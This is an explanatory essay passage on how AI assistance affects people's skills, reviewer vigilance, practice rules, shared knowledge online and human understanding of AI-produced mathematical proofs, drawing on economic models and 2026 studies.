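In their example, a worker planning for ten years would use AI for 14% of her work and keep 86% of her potential skill. A manager who expects to stay for three years would have her use AI for 26%, which leaves the worker with about 75% of her potential skill. Under their equations, using AI that much from the start would first raise her output by about 22%, then lower it to about 6% below where it began. Judged over her ten-year horizon, the early gain and later loss almost cancel, so she is worse off if her skill has even a modest value elsewhere, such as in finding another job.

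The harm can be much greater with a tool that mainly helps beginners. Beginners then use it most and learn least, which makes them depend on it more, while experienced workers hardly use it and keep improving. In the theory, workers who start just below a certain skill level eventually lose all their skill, while those who start just above it reach their full potential. A slightly more impatient manager can put a worker below that level.

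This theory describes a single worker and assumes that every use of AI displaces practice. It doesn't fit the customer-support agents who learned from an AI's suggestions, or the Norwegian endoscopists, who showed no clear loss of skill. It does help explain why a firm might not notice a problem. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument to whole organisations and finds that AI reduces the wage bill whether or not a firm is still training successors to its experts, so a firm can't tell from the savings whether that training has stopped.

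In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) also find that more help from AI can lower productivity in the long run, because people make less effort and so develop less skill. They suggest extra training, or making AI slightly inconvenient to use so that people keep doing some of the work. The Berlin experiment is a reason to test such obstacles first, since students who had to wait for their AI tutor did no better.

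### Paying people to stay alert

A skilled reviewer is of little use if she stops paying attention. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described a *human-AI contracting paradox*, in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as AI gets better.

Suppose a reviewer can either accept an AI's answer or check it, an effort she values at €1. Checking catches any error, and her employer pays a bonus for every correct answer. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, checking raises her chance of a bonus by only two percentage points, so the bonus must be at least €1/0.02 = €50 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 0.2% of the time, the bonus must be at least €500. The employer has to pay this on nearly every answer, including all those the AI would have got right anyway.

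According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm in this position may sensibly delay using the AI, let it work unsupervised and accept some failures, or even choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Oversight is cheaper when people can predict which tasks an AI will do well and which it will do badly, because they know where to focus.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the problem affects any payment based only on the accuracy of the final answers, including payments based on random spot checks. Its solution is to plant errors. If 5% of the AI's answers contain a planted error, and the reviewer earns €20 for each one she corrects, checking earns her an average of €1 per task however accurate the AI normally is. The employer pays that €1 instead of €50 or €500.

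Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that luggage screeners examine. Planted errors also give people practice and help the employer measure their skill. But reviewers must not be able to tell which errors are planted, and they may get good at finding only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Yin and colleagues also assume that people work only for money. Many doctors and engineers would check carefully for other reasons, though probably not forever if they never found an error.

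### Rules that require practice

In some industries, regulators decide how much practice workers must keep up. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Operators also take a practical test every year and rehearse specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

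American airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. This rule doesn't ensure that they fly much by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual flying. But a government audit in 2016 found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who relied on automation stayed proficient at manual flying, and lacked a good way to find out how often they flew manually.

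A minimum number of landings is easy to count, but the simulator study of airline pilots suggests that it may protect the wrong skills. The pilots flew by hand fairly well but had more trouble keeping track of where they were. The reactor rules cover more of what an operator would need because they combine ordinary shifts with tests and rehearsed emergencies. Gan and Gan propose a similar combination for people who check automated work, with the minimum based on how many errors people need to catch unaided rather than hours worked.

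The European Union's AI Act is less specific. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to test whether they could manage without it.

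These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 4 of the Act concerns *AI literacy*, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly, and covers ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. The Omnibus kept this duty but softened it. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level of it. Someone can also understand AI well and still have lost the skill needed to work without it, like a radiologist who knows how often her AI misses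 tumours but can't find them herself.

### Which skills can lapse?

Keeping up every skill would waste much of what AI offers. Practice takes time, and people who practise on real work may do it worse than the AI would. Even in Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation that stopped practising missed fewer errors overall. Margondai and colleagues add that few people think literacy has diminished human thought, although it replaced much memorising. Caosun and Aral expect that it's better to completely hand over work such as data entry and form letters, because the AI alone can produce more than a fully skilled person.

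An organisation can also prepare for failure without keeping the skill itself. It may have a second automated checker, or be able to postpone decisions, suspend a service or call in outside experts. Gan and Gan conclude that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if one of these measures would protect it in time.

A rough test is to compare the yearly cost of keeping a skill with the harm it would prevent. Suppose an import company uses AI to fill in customs forms, and the AI fails twice a year for three days each time. If having staff who can fill in the forms by hand would save €2,000 in delays for each day of failure, their skill is worth 2 × 3 × €2,000 = €12,000 a year, so it makes sense to spend €5,000 a year on practice. If the company could switch to another AI within half a day, the skill would be worth only €2,000 a year, which is less than the practice costs, and the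 company should let it lapse.

This test works badly for rare disasters, because few organisations have seen enough of them to estimate how often they happen. A minimum standard, such as catching half of all errors whenever the AI is down, doesn't need that estimate. Such a standard is more suitable where a mistake could kill someone and the decision can't wait.

The test also works only if somebody notices the failure. If the AI begins to give plausible wrong answers, people with the skill may be the only ones who realize it needs replacing, so their skill is worth keeping even if a replacement is ready.

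For Njeri, the difficult case is diagnosing without the AI. She needs to be able to do it when the connection fails and a sick child is waiting, but she doesn't have to see every patient unaided to stay in practice. Clinics could use rehearsed cases for some of that practice. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. Rehearsed cases may not cover everything she would see in a real clinic, though.

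The time it takes to recover a skill depends partly on whether other people still have it. A clinic that has let a skill lapse can hire a teacher or borrow a specialist, as long as some remain. But if every clinic relies on the others to keep the skill, there may be nobody left to teach it.

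## Can a society's shared knowledge shrink as AI advice improves?

A profession's shared knowledge lasts only if enough of its members maintain it. When a doctor works out why a patient isn't responding to a drug, she may tell colleagues or write up the case, and their patients benefit too. If an AI solves the case for her, the patient may do just as well, but she has less to pass on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which shared knowledge can shrink, and under some conditions vanish, even when everyone is acting sensibly by taking the AI's advice.

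### What a good decision requires

Each person in the model has a decision to make and needs both general and context-specific knowledge to make it well. Let *X* be the precision of the general knowledge, which everyone shares, and *Y* the precision of what she knows about her own case. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate, so it is high when the estimate is likely to be close to the truth.) An estimate counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. The chance of this, *P*, is 68% at a precision of 1 and 95% at a precision of 4. Her expected payoff is

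*a* × *P*(*X*) + *b* × *P*(*X*) × *P*(*Y*) − *e*^α / α

Here *a* is the value of getting only the general part right, *b* is the extra value of getting both right, and the last term is the burden of her effort *e*, where α is greater than 1. There is no term for *Y* alone, so in this model a doctor who misunderstands the disease gains nothing from knowing a patient's symptoms exactly.

*Y* is the sum of what she knows at the start, what her own effort adds, and what the AI tells her. If each unit of effort adds *k* to *Y*, she works until a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her:

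*b* × *P*(*X*) × *k* × *p*(*Y*) = *e*^(α − 1)

where *p*(*Y*) is how much her chance of being right rises with a little more precision. The left side is her reward for learning. It rises with *X*, because someone who understands a disease gets more out of examining the patient. It falls as the AI improves. Suppose the AI raises *Y* from 1 to 4. Her chance of getting the case right goes from 68% to 95%, but her reward for learning a little more herself falls by 89%.

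A person's effort to learn also adds slightly to everyone's general knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own program, but if she publishes the solution, she saves other people the same trouble. One person's contribution is too small to improve her own later decisions, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work. When AI replaces the learning people do for their own benefit, they also stop producing the knowledge that helped others.

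### How the stock wears away

General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases, drugs and technologies appear. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore use this rule for the stock:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + new learning) + drift

New learning is proportional to people's effort and to the number of people who pool what they learn. Learning reduces uncertainty, measured by 1/*X*, and drift adds some back each period.

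Suppose drift is 0.1, *X* is 5, and new learning is 5 per period. Then 1/*X*(next) = 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so *X* stays at 5. If new learning halves to 2.5, then 1/*X*(next) = 1/7.5 + 0.1 = 0.233, and *X* falls to 4.29. If new learning stays at 2.5, *X* keeps falling, but more slowly each period, until it settles at about 3.9.

So far the damage is small, since the chance of getting the general part right has fallen from 97% to 95%. But a lower *X* also reduces the reward for effort, so people learn less, which lowers *X* again.

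### When the decline feeds on itself

Whether this decline stops depends on how much people reduce their effort when the reward shrinks. The *elasticity* of effort is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward falls by 1%. In this model, it equals 1/(α − 1).

A small stock takes very little learning to maintain. With drift of 0.1, holding *X* at 5 takes 5 units of new learning per period, but holding it at 0.1 takes only about 0.001. For small stocks, the learning required is roughly proportional to *X*².

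Suppose people are learning just enough to maintain a small stock, and the stock then falls to a hundredth of its size. They now need only a ten-thousandth as much new learning to maintain it. Their reward for effort falls to about a tenth, because *P*(*X*) is proportional to the square root of *X* when *X* is small. If the elasticity is 2, effort falls to a hundredth, which is far more than they need, and the stock recovers. If the elasticity is 5, effort falls to a hundred-thousandth, which is only a tenth of what they need, and the stock shrinks towards zero. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, or α − 1 = 1/4, so zero is stable only when α − 1 is below 1/4.

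In that case, a healthy stock can also last, with a tipping point between it and zero. If the elasticity is 10, the stock starts at 5, as in the example above, and people's own effort makes up only a small part of *Y* (to simplify the arithmetic), the tipping point is about 0.9, so the healthy stock is in little danger. An AI that lowers the reward for learning by 5% reduces the stock to about 3.7 and raises the tipping point to 1.2. If the AI lowers the reward by 10%, no positive stock can last. The healthy stock disappears abruptly, before it has shrunk to low values.

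An elasticity of 10 means people cut their effort by about two-thirds when the reward falls by a tenth. That seems extreme for a doctor, who has to pass examinations and can be sued, but it may be less so for someone who looks things up only to fix a printer.

### Why welfare peaks before the AI is perfect

Knowledge can shrink a lot even without a tipping point. The next table uses the same invented example, but with an elasticity of only 2. A decision counts as good only if both parts are right.

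| Chance of getting the specific part right | Long-run stock *X* | Chance of getting the general part right | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 5.0 | 97% | 67% |
| 78% | 3.5 | 94% | 73% |
| 84% | 2.4 | 88% | 74% |
| 92% | 1.0 | 68% | 63% |
| 95% | 0.4 | 45% | 43% |

At first, the AI's help outweighs the loss of general knowledge. After about 84%, each improvement in the AI adds less than the one before, while the loss of general knowledge does more and more harm. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare follows this pattern more generally, under a mild condition on how much people initially know about their own case. If effort is very elastic, welfare also falls to zero at the point where knowledge collapses.

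Nobody in the table made a mistake. People in the last row inherited so little knowledge because earlier generations used the AI too, but given what they inherited, they are better off using it than they would be without it.

This leads to an unusual policy proposal to add random noise to the AI's advice so that people keep learning. If the stock of shared knowledge is already below the tipping point, the regulator would first block the advice entirely until people had rebuilt the stock, then allow advice up to the best level of accuracy. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, calls that level a "sweet spot" in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026).

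The proposal has problems even within the model. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by their average result over an unlimited future, which gives no weight to the people who go without good advice during the ban. The best level of precision can also be close to the level at which knowledge collapses. It is at least 80% of that level in very large communities where effort is elastic enough for a collapse. A regulator who set the limit slightly too high could therefore cause the collapse the policy is meant to prevent.

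### Can machines refill the stock?

In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues say this assumption fits fields where checking a new idea is slow or costly. They acknowledge that AI can make real discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. The AI proofs of 2026 are a much stronger example of this than those they had when they wrote.

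The paper therefore adds a version in which machines contribute a fixed amount of new knowledge each period, so the stock can never fall to zero. In the worked example, machines that supplied 2.5 units per period would hold *X* at 3.9 even if no person learned anything. More accurate advice still lowers the stock in this version, but only because the machines' contribution stays the same as the advice improves. In practice, progress in AI probably raises both the accuracy of the advice and the amount machines contribute.

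AI might also help people pool what they learn. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, as AI approaches perfect accuracy, this preserves the stock of shared knowledge only if pooling improves very quickly. With an elasticity of 2, the effective size of the community sharing its knowledge would have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit of precision in the AI's advice.

A third extension lets people partly separate the two kinds of learning. If even a little effort adds substantially to general knowledge, the stock is harder to destroy. For example, if contributions rise with the square root of effort, a stock of zero is stable only when the elasticity is above 8.

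Maher Kallel and Mohamed El Louadi examined the model in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (July 2026). They think its easiest assumption to refute is that AI adds no general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicted protein structures for biologists everywhere to use. They add that AI could make each hour of human effort more useful to others, for instance by helping a clinician turn a difficult case into a published report.

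Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model has a fixed list of what counts as knowledge, so it can record the loss of old skills but not the arrival of new ones, such as judging an AI's work or framing a problem for it. The objection is reasonable, although they acknowledge that they don't show that the new skills make up for the old ones.

The assumption that specific knowledge is worthless on its own matters just as much. If specific knowledge had even a little value by itself, people would still have some reason to learn when *X* was zero, so the stock would start to grow again. Much advice does have this value. A patient of the AI system that prescribes medicine in Utah can take the right pill without any medical knowledge, whereas Njeri needed to understand hearts to act on the yellow box.

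But that patient still depends on somebody having current general knowledge. If a new strain of an infection doesn't respond to the usual drug, a person or a machine has to notice. So when an AI takes over the whole decision, the important question is whether it learns about changes as quickly as the people it replaced did, or relies on what they used to write down.

### Who trains the next experts?

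The model also treats all learners as alike. Hollis Robbins objected that every society has people whose main work is to maintain and pass on knowledge, and compared them to grandmothers in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues have argued that humans evolved long lives partly because older women helped to feed and raise their grandchildren. A senior doctor who teaches and writes guidelines works for her reputation and her students, so good AI advice about one patient doesn't remove her reason to work.

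In the equations, these experts have the same effect as machines that make discoveries. If they added only 0.5 units per period in the worked example, a tenth of the original learning, *X* would settle at 2 instead of zero. Acemoglu and colleagues make a related point when they say that compulsory medical training makes doctors' effort less elastic. Licensing rules for pilots and reactor operators might do the same.

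But experts start as beginners, and if good AI advice leaves beginners with little reason to learn, fewer will become the experts who are supposed to protect the stock. Robbins's experts would then delay the collapse by about one career. If they retired without successors and nobody else learned anything, *X* would fall from 2 to 1 in five periods and to 0.5 in another ten.

Some people would presumably still train, because they enjoy the subject or hospitals would pay them to. They would also need someone good to learn from. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) examines this problem for tacit knowledge, which beginners can get only by working alongside an expert.

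In Ide's theory, people spend one period as novices and the next as experts, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert she worked for. The best experts take on several novices, so their methods spread. Suppose ten leading lawyers train three novices each, so that thirty people in the next generation know what the leaders know. If AI does a third of the novices' work, each leader may need only two novices, and twenty people learn from the best. The other ten go to weaker lawyers who previously couldn't afford to hire.

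Output rises immediately, because the machines do routine work better and more lawyers are in business. But the next generation is less skilled than it would have been, and growth can slow even though every novice still has a job.

Novices can't pay to work for the leaders because they have no savings and can't borrow against their future skill, which a lender couldn't seize if they failed to repay. They can offer only their labour, sometimes for almost no pay, and AI has made that labour less useful.

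AI can also have the opposite effect. If it saves the leaders enough time for each to run two projects with two novices on each, 40 people learn from the best instead of 30. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better. That evidence is mainly weaker employment among young workers and reports that some graduates are joining smaller, mid-tier firms. Nobody has yet tracked whether AI has changed who trains whom.

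### What has happened to public knowledge online

The best-known evidence for the model comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites.

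The decline has since become much larger. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than two million questions about 30 programming languages. Three years after ChatGPT's release, people asked roughly 80% fewer questions than the earlier trend implied.

Easy questions disappeared first. Among questions about Python, the most popular language on the site, basic ones fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. But the number of advanced questions may still have fallen. If the number of Python questions also fell by 80%, then for every 100 questions people would have asked, they asked only 20, of which about 11 were advanced, instead of about 15.

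Losing easy questions may not mean losing knowledge, since many of them already had answers elsewhere. In the model, learning about things that have changed matters most. People still ask about such things in public. For example, the share of questions about OpenAI's own programming tools rose nearly twentyfold. But answering easy questions also gave beginners practice, and Han and colleagues worry that this way into the profession is closing.

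AI may not be responsible for the whole decline. On a similar site for developers who use Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) points out that cryptocurrency prices also slumped in 2022 and 2023, and that an earlier slump had cut questions by 64%. The site's most experienced members had begun to leave before ChatGPT existed, and their share of accepted answers fell from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022.

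Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion groups, shows no such decline. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 practical advice groups, on subjects like law and personal finance, with 90 hobby groups, on subjects like knitting. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice groups rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby groups, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts hadn't increased enough to hide a fall as large as earlier studies of Reddit had reported.

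Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. They often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of online group were already growing or shrinking at different rates. This weakens the 25% estimate for Stack Overflow, since something other than ChatGPT could have affected that site alone. Earlier trends are a less convincing explanation of the later 80% figure, because the fastest earlier decline they describe was about 18% a year, or 45% over three years.

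The evidence from Wikipedia is mixed. People are reading it less, partly because search engines now answer questions directly. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington study which found that Google's AI summaries reduced visits to Wikipedia from searches by about 5%, though Google disputes the measure. The Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) confirms that human readership is falling but says the size of the fall is uncertain because the Foundation has changed how it detects automated visitors.

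A loss of readers would reduce new learning only if people also wrote less. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost readers compared with other articles. They also saw signs of fewer edits, but that result was inconclusive. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar helped write this study and cite it as support in the introduction to their model. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports fewer active editors overall and a steep drop in new accounts.

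Two longer studies seem to disagree about the cause. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) fitted a model to Wikipedia's growth before and after ChatGPT's release and found that AI additions had risen while human contributions had fallen. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly 25 years of edits and found little evidence that AI had changed the long-running trends. If human contributions were already declining, a comparison of two periods would show a fall even if AI had no effect. English Wikipedia's editors do consider AI-generated text a threat, and decided in March 2026 to block it.

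All these studies count public activity, which is only a rough guide to the new learning in the model. A programmer who used to ask a question on Stack Overflow may now solve the problem with an AI and record the answer in her company's private files. She still learns something, even though the answer never becomes public. Her conversation may also help an AI company train its next AI system, which would pass some of the knowledge on to other users.

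Kallel and El Louadi's most important criticism is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort, although the possibility of collapse depends on it. They suggest comparing workplaces that adopt AI at different times and counting what people contribute to shared records. The experiments on AI and learning mostly test the effect of getting help, not how people's effort changes as the help becomes more accurate.

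They also list findings that would count against the theory, such as people using the time AI saves them to work on harder problems and publish the results. Kallel and El Louadi add a prediction that AI's own advice will get worse where people stop contributing. This isn't a result of the original model, in which the AI's advice on individual cases stays accurate while general knowledge disappears.

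They argue that people made similar predictions about writing, printing and the internet, and were wrong. This is a good reason to doubt any confident forecast of collapse, though they acknowledge that AI, unlike those tools, can do the reasoning itself.

### When everyone learns from the same source

Shared knowledge can also become narrower without becoming less precise. In 2024 Andrew Peterson simulated people who could learn either from the full range of human knowledge or, more cheaply, from an AI that gave mostly typical answers. When the AI was 20% cheaper, the public's picture of what was known ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as it did without the discount. Unusual ideas disappeared because too few people looked for them. The simulation assumes that the AI leaves out unusual ideas, but users can partly overcome this by asking for them.

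Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study an AI that learns from what people believe while people learn from the AI. Suppose a large group of people mostly listen to each other, and their opinion already counts for too much in public discussion. An AI trained on that discussion repeats the opinion to everyone, people move towards it, and the next version of the AI trains on a discussion that favours it even more. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its sources reliably improves on having no AI, unless the designers know a lot about who listens to whom. Separate AI systems that each learn from people who know about one subject reliably help, because a mistake in one subject doesn't spread to the others.

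### Pooling knowledge instead of blurring advice

The proposal to make AI less accurate has little chance of being widely adopted. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, no company wants to make its product worse, and a country that forced its companies to do so would fall behind others. The policy would also be hard to defend to a patient who was deliberately given wrong advice. Rules for a single profession are more realistic, especially if they limit when people see the advice instead of how good it is. AI Consult, for example, already waits for the officer's own notes before it comments.

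Better pooling of what people learn avoids these drawbacks. In the model, it always makes people better off, because each person's effort helps more people and the larger stock of shared knowledge gives everyone more reason to learn. Kallel and El Louadi recommend supporting open repositories, professional bodies and universities that check and publish what practitioners find out, and crediting people for useful contributions. A country or profession can do this without others' agreement.

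A clinic network like Penda could search its records of a thousand visits a day for patterns that no single officer would notice, such as a drug that has stopped working in one district, and publish what it finds. The officers would contribute to general knowledge without extra work. But the records would show the pattern only if officers kept examining patients closely and writing down what they saw, including details the AI hadn't prompted them to record.

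## Does it matter whether people understand what machines have found out?

A clinic's records might show that a drug has stopped working without showing why. Doctors could switch to another drug at once, but knowing the reason would help them guess which drugs will fail next. AI systems now produce many results that people have good reason to accept but can't yet explain, especially in mathematics.

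### Knowing that and understanding why

If a specialist tells a mother that her baby breathes fast because of a hole in his heart, she knows the cause. But she doesn't understand why the hole makes him breathe fast unless she knows how it affects the flow of blood.

In 2016 the philosopher Alison Hills described this kind of understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who has it can follow an explanation, give it in her own words, and draw the conclusion from the reasons herself. She can also do this when the facts are slightly different. The mother can repeat what the specialist said, but she can't work out what a smaller hole, or one in a different place, would do. She will have to do some thinking of her own before she can, however much she trusts the specialist.

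Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding means grasping how pieces of information explain and support one another, and that people can reach it by luck. Someone might happen to pick the one accurate history of the Comanche from a shelf of inaccurate ones. Kvanvig thought she could understand from it why they dominated the southern plains of North America, even if her luck kept her from knowing it. Other philosophers, such as Stephen Grimm, think that understanding is a kind of knowledge.

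Catherine Elgin adds that people can understand something through statements that aren't strictly true. To explain why heating a gas raises its pressure, physicists treat its molecules as points that don't attract one another, although real molecules take up space and attract each other. If Elgin is right, a rough sketch of a proof can give people more understanding than a complete proof that runs to millions of lines.

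### Trusting experts and trusting machines

People can't check most of what they believe, as the philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). Few people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have read the studies, and fewer could judge them. Hardwig argued that it is rational to believe an expert if you have good reason to think the expert has good reasons, and that it may even be irrational to insist on making up your own mind.

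Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors. They had different specialities, and some wouldn't have known how the others had arrived at the number in the paper. In his view, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows the result and no single member does.

On one view, nothing important changes when the expert is a machine. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he now assumes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. He trusts their record as a patient trusts a good doctor's, but he has a better reason than the patient does, because many of these proofs have passed Lean's checks. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson notes that this is a stricter test than mathematical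 journals normally apply.

On the opposite view, something is lost when nobody understands a result. Hardwig's chains of trust end with people who have the evidence and understand it, so a patient can suppose that somebody could answer her questions. If an AI writes a proof that nobody has read, there is no such person at the end of the chain. Hardwig added in 1991 that trusting an expert involves trusting her character, since she has to be honest, careful and aware of the limits of her competence. The risk of losing her career gives a scientist a reason not to fake results, and an AI doesn't face that risk.

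An author's character matters little for a proof in Lean, because a program can check the proof even if a liar wrote it. Character matters much more for a diagnosis or a research plan, which no program can check. But even with a perfect proof, people may lack someone who can explain why the result holds and what else follows from it, as an expert usually can.

### Three proofs and their readers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, which came to 719 manuscripts after it withdrew three. The blogger Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that an internal model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution.

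One of them proved the *Unique Games Conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which every point of a network needs a colour. Each link has a rule that, once one end has its colour, allows only one colour at the other end. If it is possible to obey every rule, a solution is easy to find, because someone can choose a colour for one point and follow the links. But suppose a few rules have to be broken. The conjecture states that no fast method can then reliably tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can. (This assumes that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution, as most experts believe.)

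The result sets limits on many other problems. One example is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the largest possible number of links. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee even slightly more.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), written the next day, Aaronson reported that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without an AI's help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component of the proof achieved, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. By the end of the evening she could say that the proof used a strange new code with a recursive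 construction, and that it also proved the main applications directly. She suspected a more natural proof might exist, using a code she already knew.

In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved *VP ≠ VNP*, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids follow the same pattern, with many more products to add or subtract. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that a 13-by-13 grid gives more than six billion products. A shortcut makes the determinant easy to calculate anyway, but Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

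More exactly, the number of additions and multiplications grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. Ignoring a constant in the exponent, Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent takes at least

*n*^((log *n*)^(1/3))

steps. The exponent is about 1.9 when *n* is 1,000 and 2.4 when *n* is a million, and it keeps growing without limit. But the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is vastly more, so the proof settles Valiant's question and still leaves mathematicians far from knowing how hard the permanent is.

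Anthropic published the proof with a note that no human mathematician had checked it, although two separate checking programs had. Within about a day, Aaronson could describe its outline. Both companies' proofs seemed to compress a calculation and then use *diagonalization*, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. He could see how this avoided one well-known obstacle to such proofs, but couldn't yet explain how it avoided another.

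People got further with the *minimum spanning tree* problem, which is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of building each possible road. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) give a method that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists already had a method that did this using random choices, and one without random choices that came extremely close. The difference is too small to matter on a real computer, so the new method is valuable mostly because it settles whether this speed is possible without random choices.

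Khanna, Putterman and Song write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They checked the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it, which meant finding out which parts were unnecessary. *Constructive Arboricity in Almost-Linear Time for Dense Graphs* (2026) also discloses that AI helped develop the ideas and proofs. It states that the researchers take full responsibility for the result, which is hard for any researcher to do without being able to follow the argument.

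### What mathematicians want from a proof

The mathematician William Thurston argued in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding of it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and the proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thought the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

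He had learned this from his own success. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about *foliations*, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject, and some advised students to stay out because Thurston was finishing it off. Thurston believed that interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to read, and he had given people answers when they wanted ways of thinking. "More than the knowledge, people want personal understanding," he wrote. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into sharing his ideas, and many others learned to use them.

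Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The original Lean proof had 17 million lines. In 2026, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the question in mathematics, as in the rest of science, is "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

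Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, had taken Thurston's side earlier in the year. *End of Civilization News* quotes his endorsement of the Leiden Declaration, a statement about the threats AI poses to the culture of mathematics. Scholze said the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. He compared mathematical ideas to children, who need years of care, and said he works on his own without AI.

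Others were more excited by the answers. Aaronson compared the results to what Galileo saw when he first pointed a telescope at the stars, though he thought understanding the solutions might take years. Alpöge expected the Riemann proof to become much simpler, and hoped that everyone who loves mathematics would be able to enjoy it. In his letter, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he said he led Claude to the right setting but that it far outpaced him near the end.

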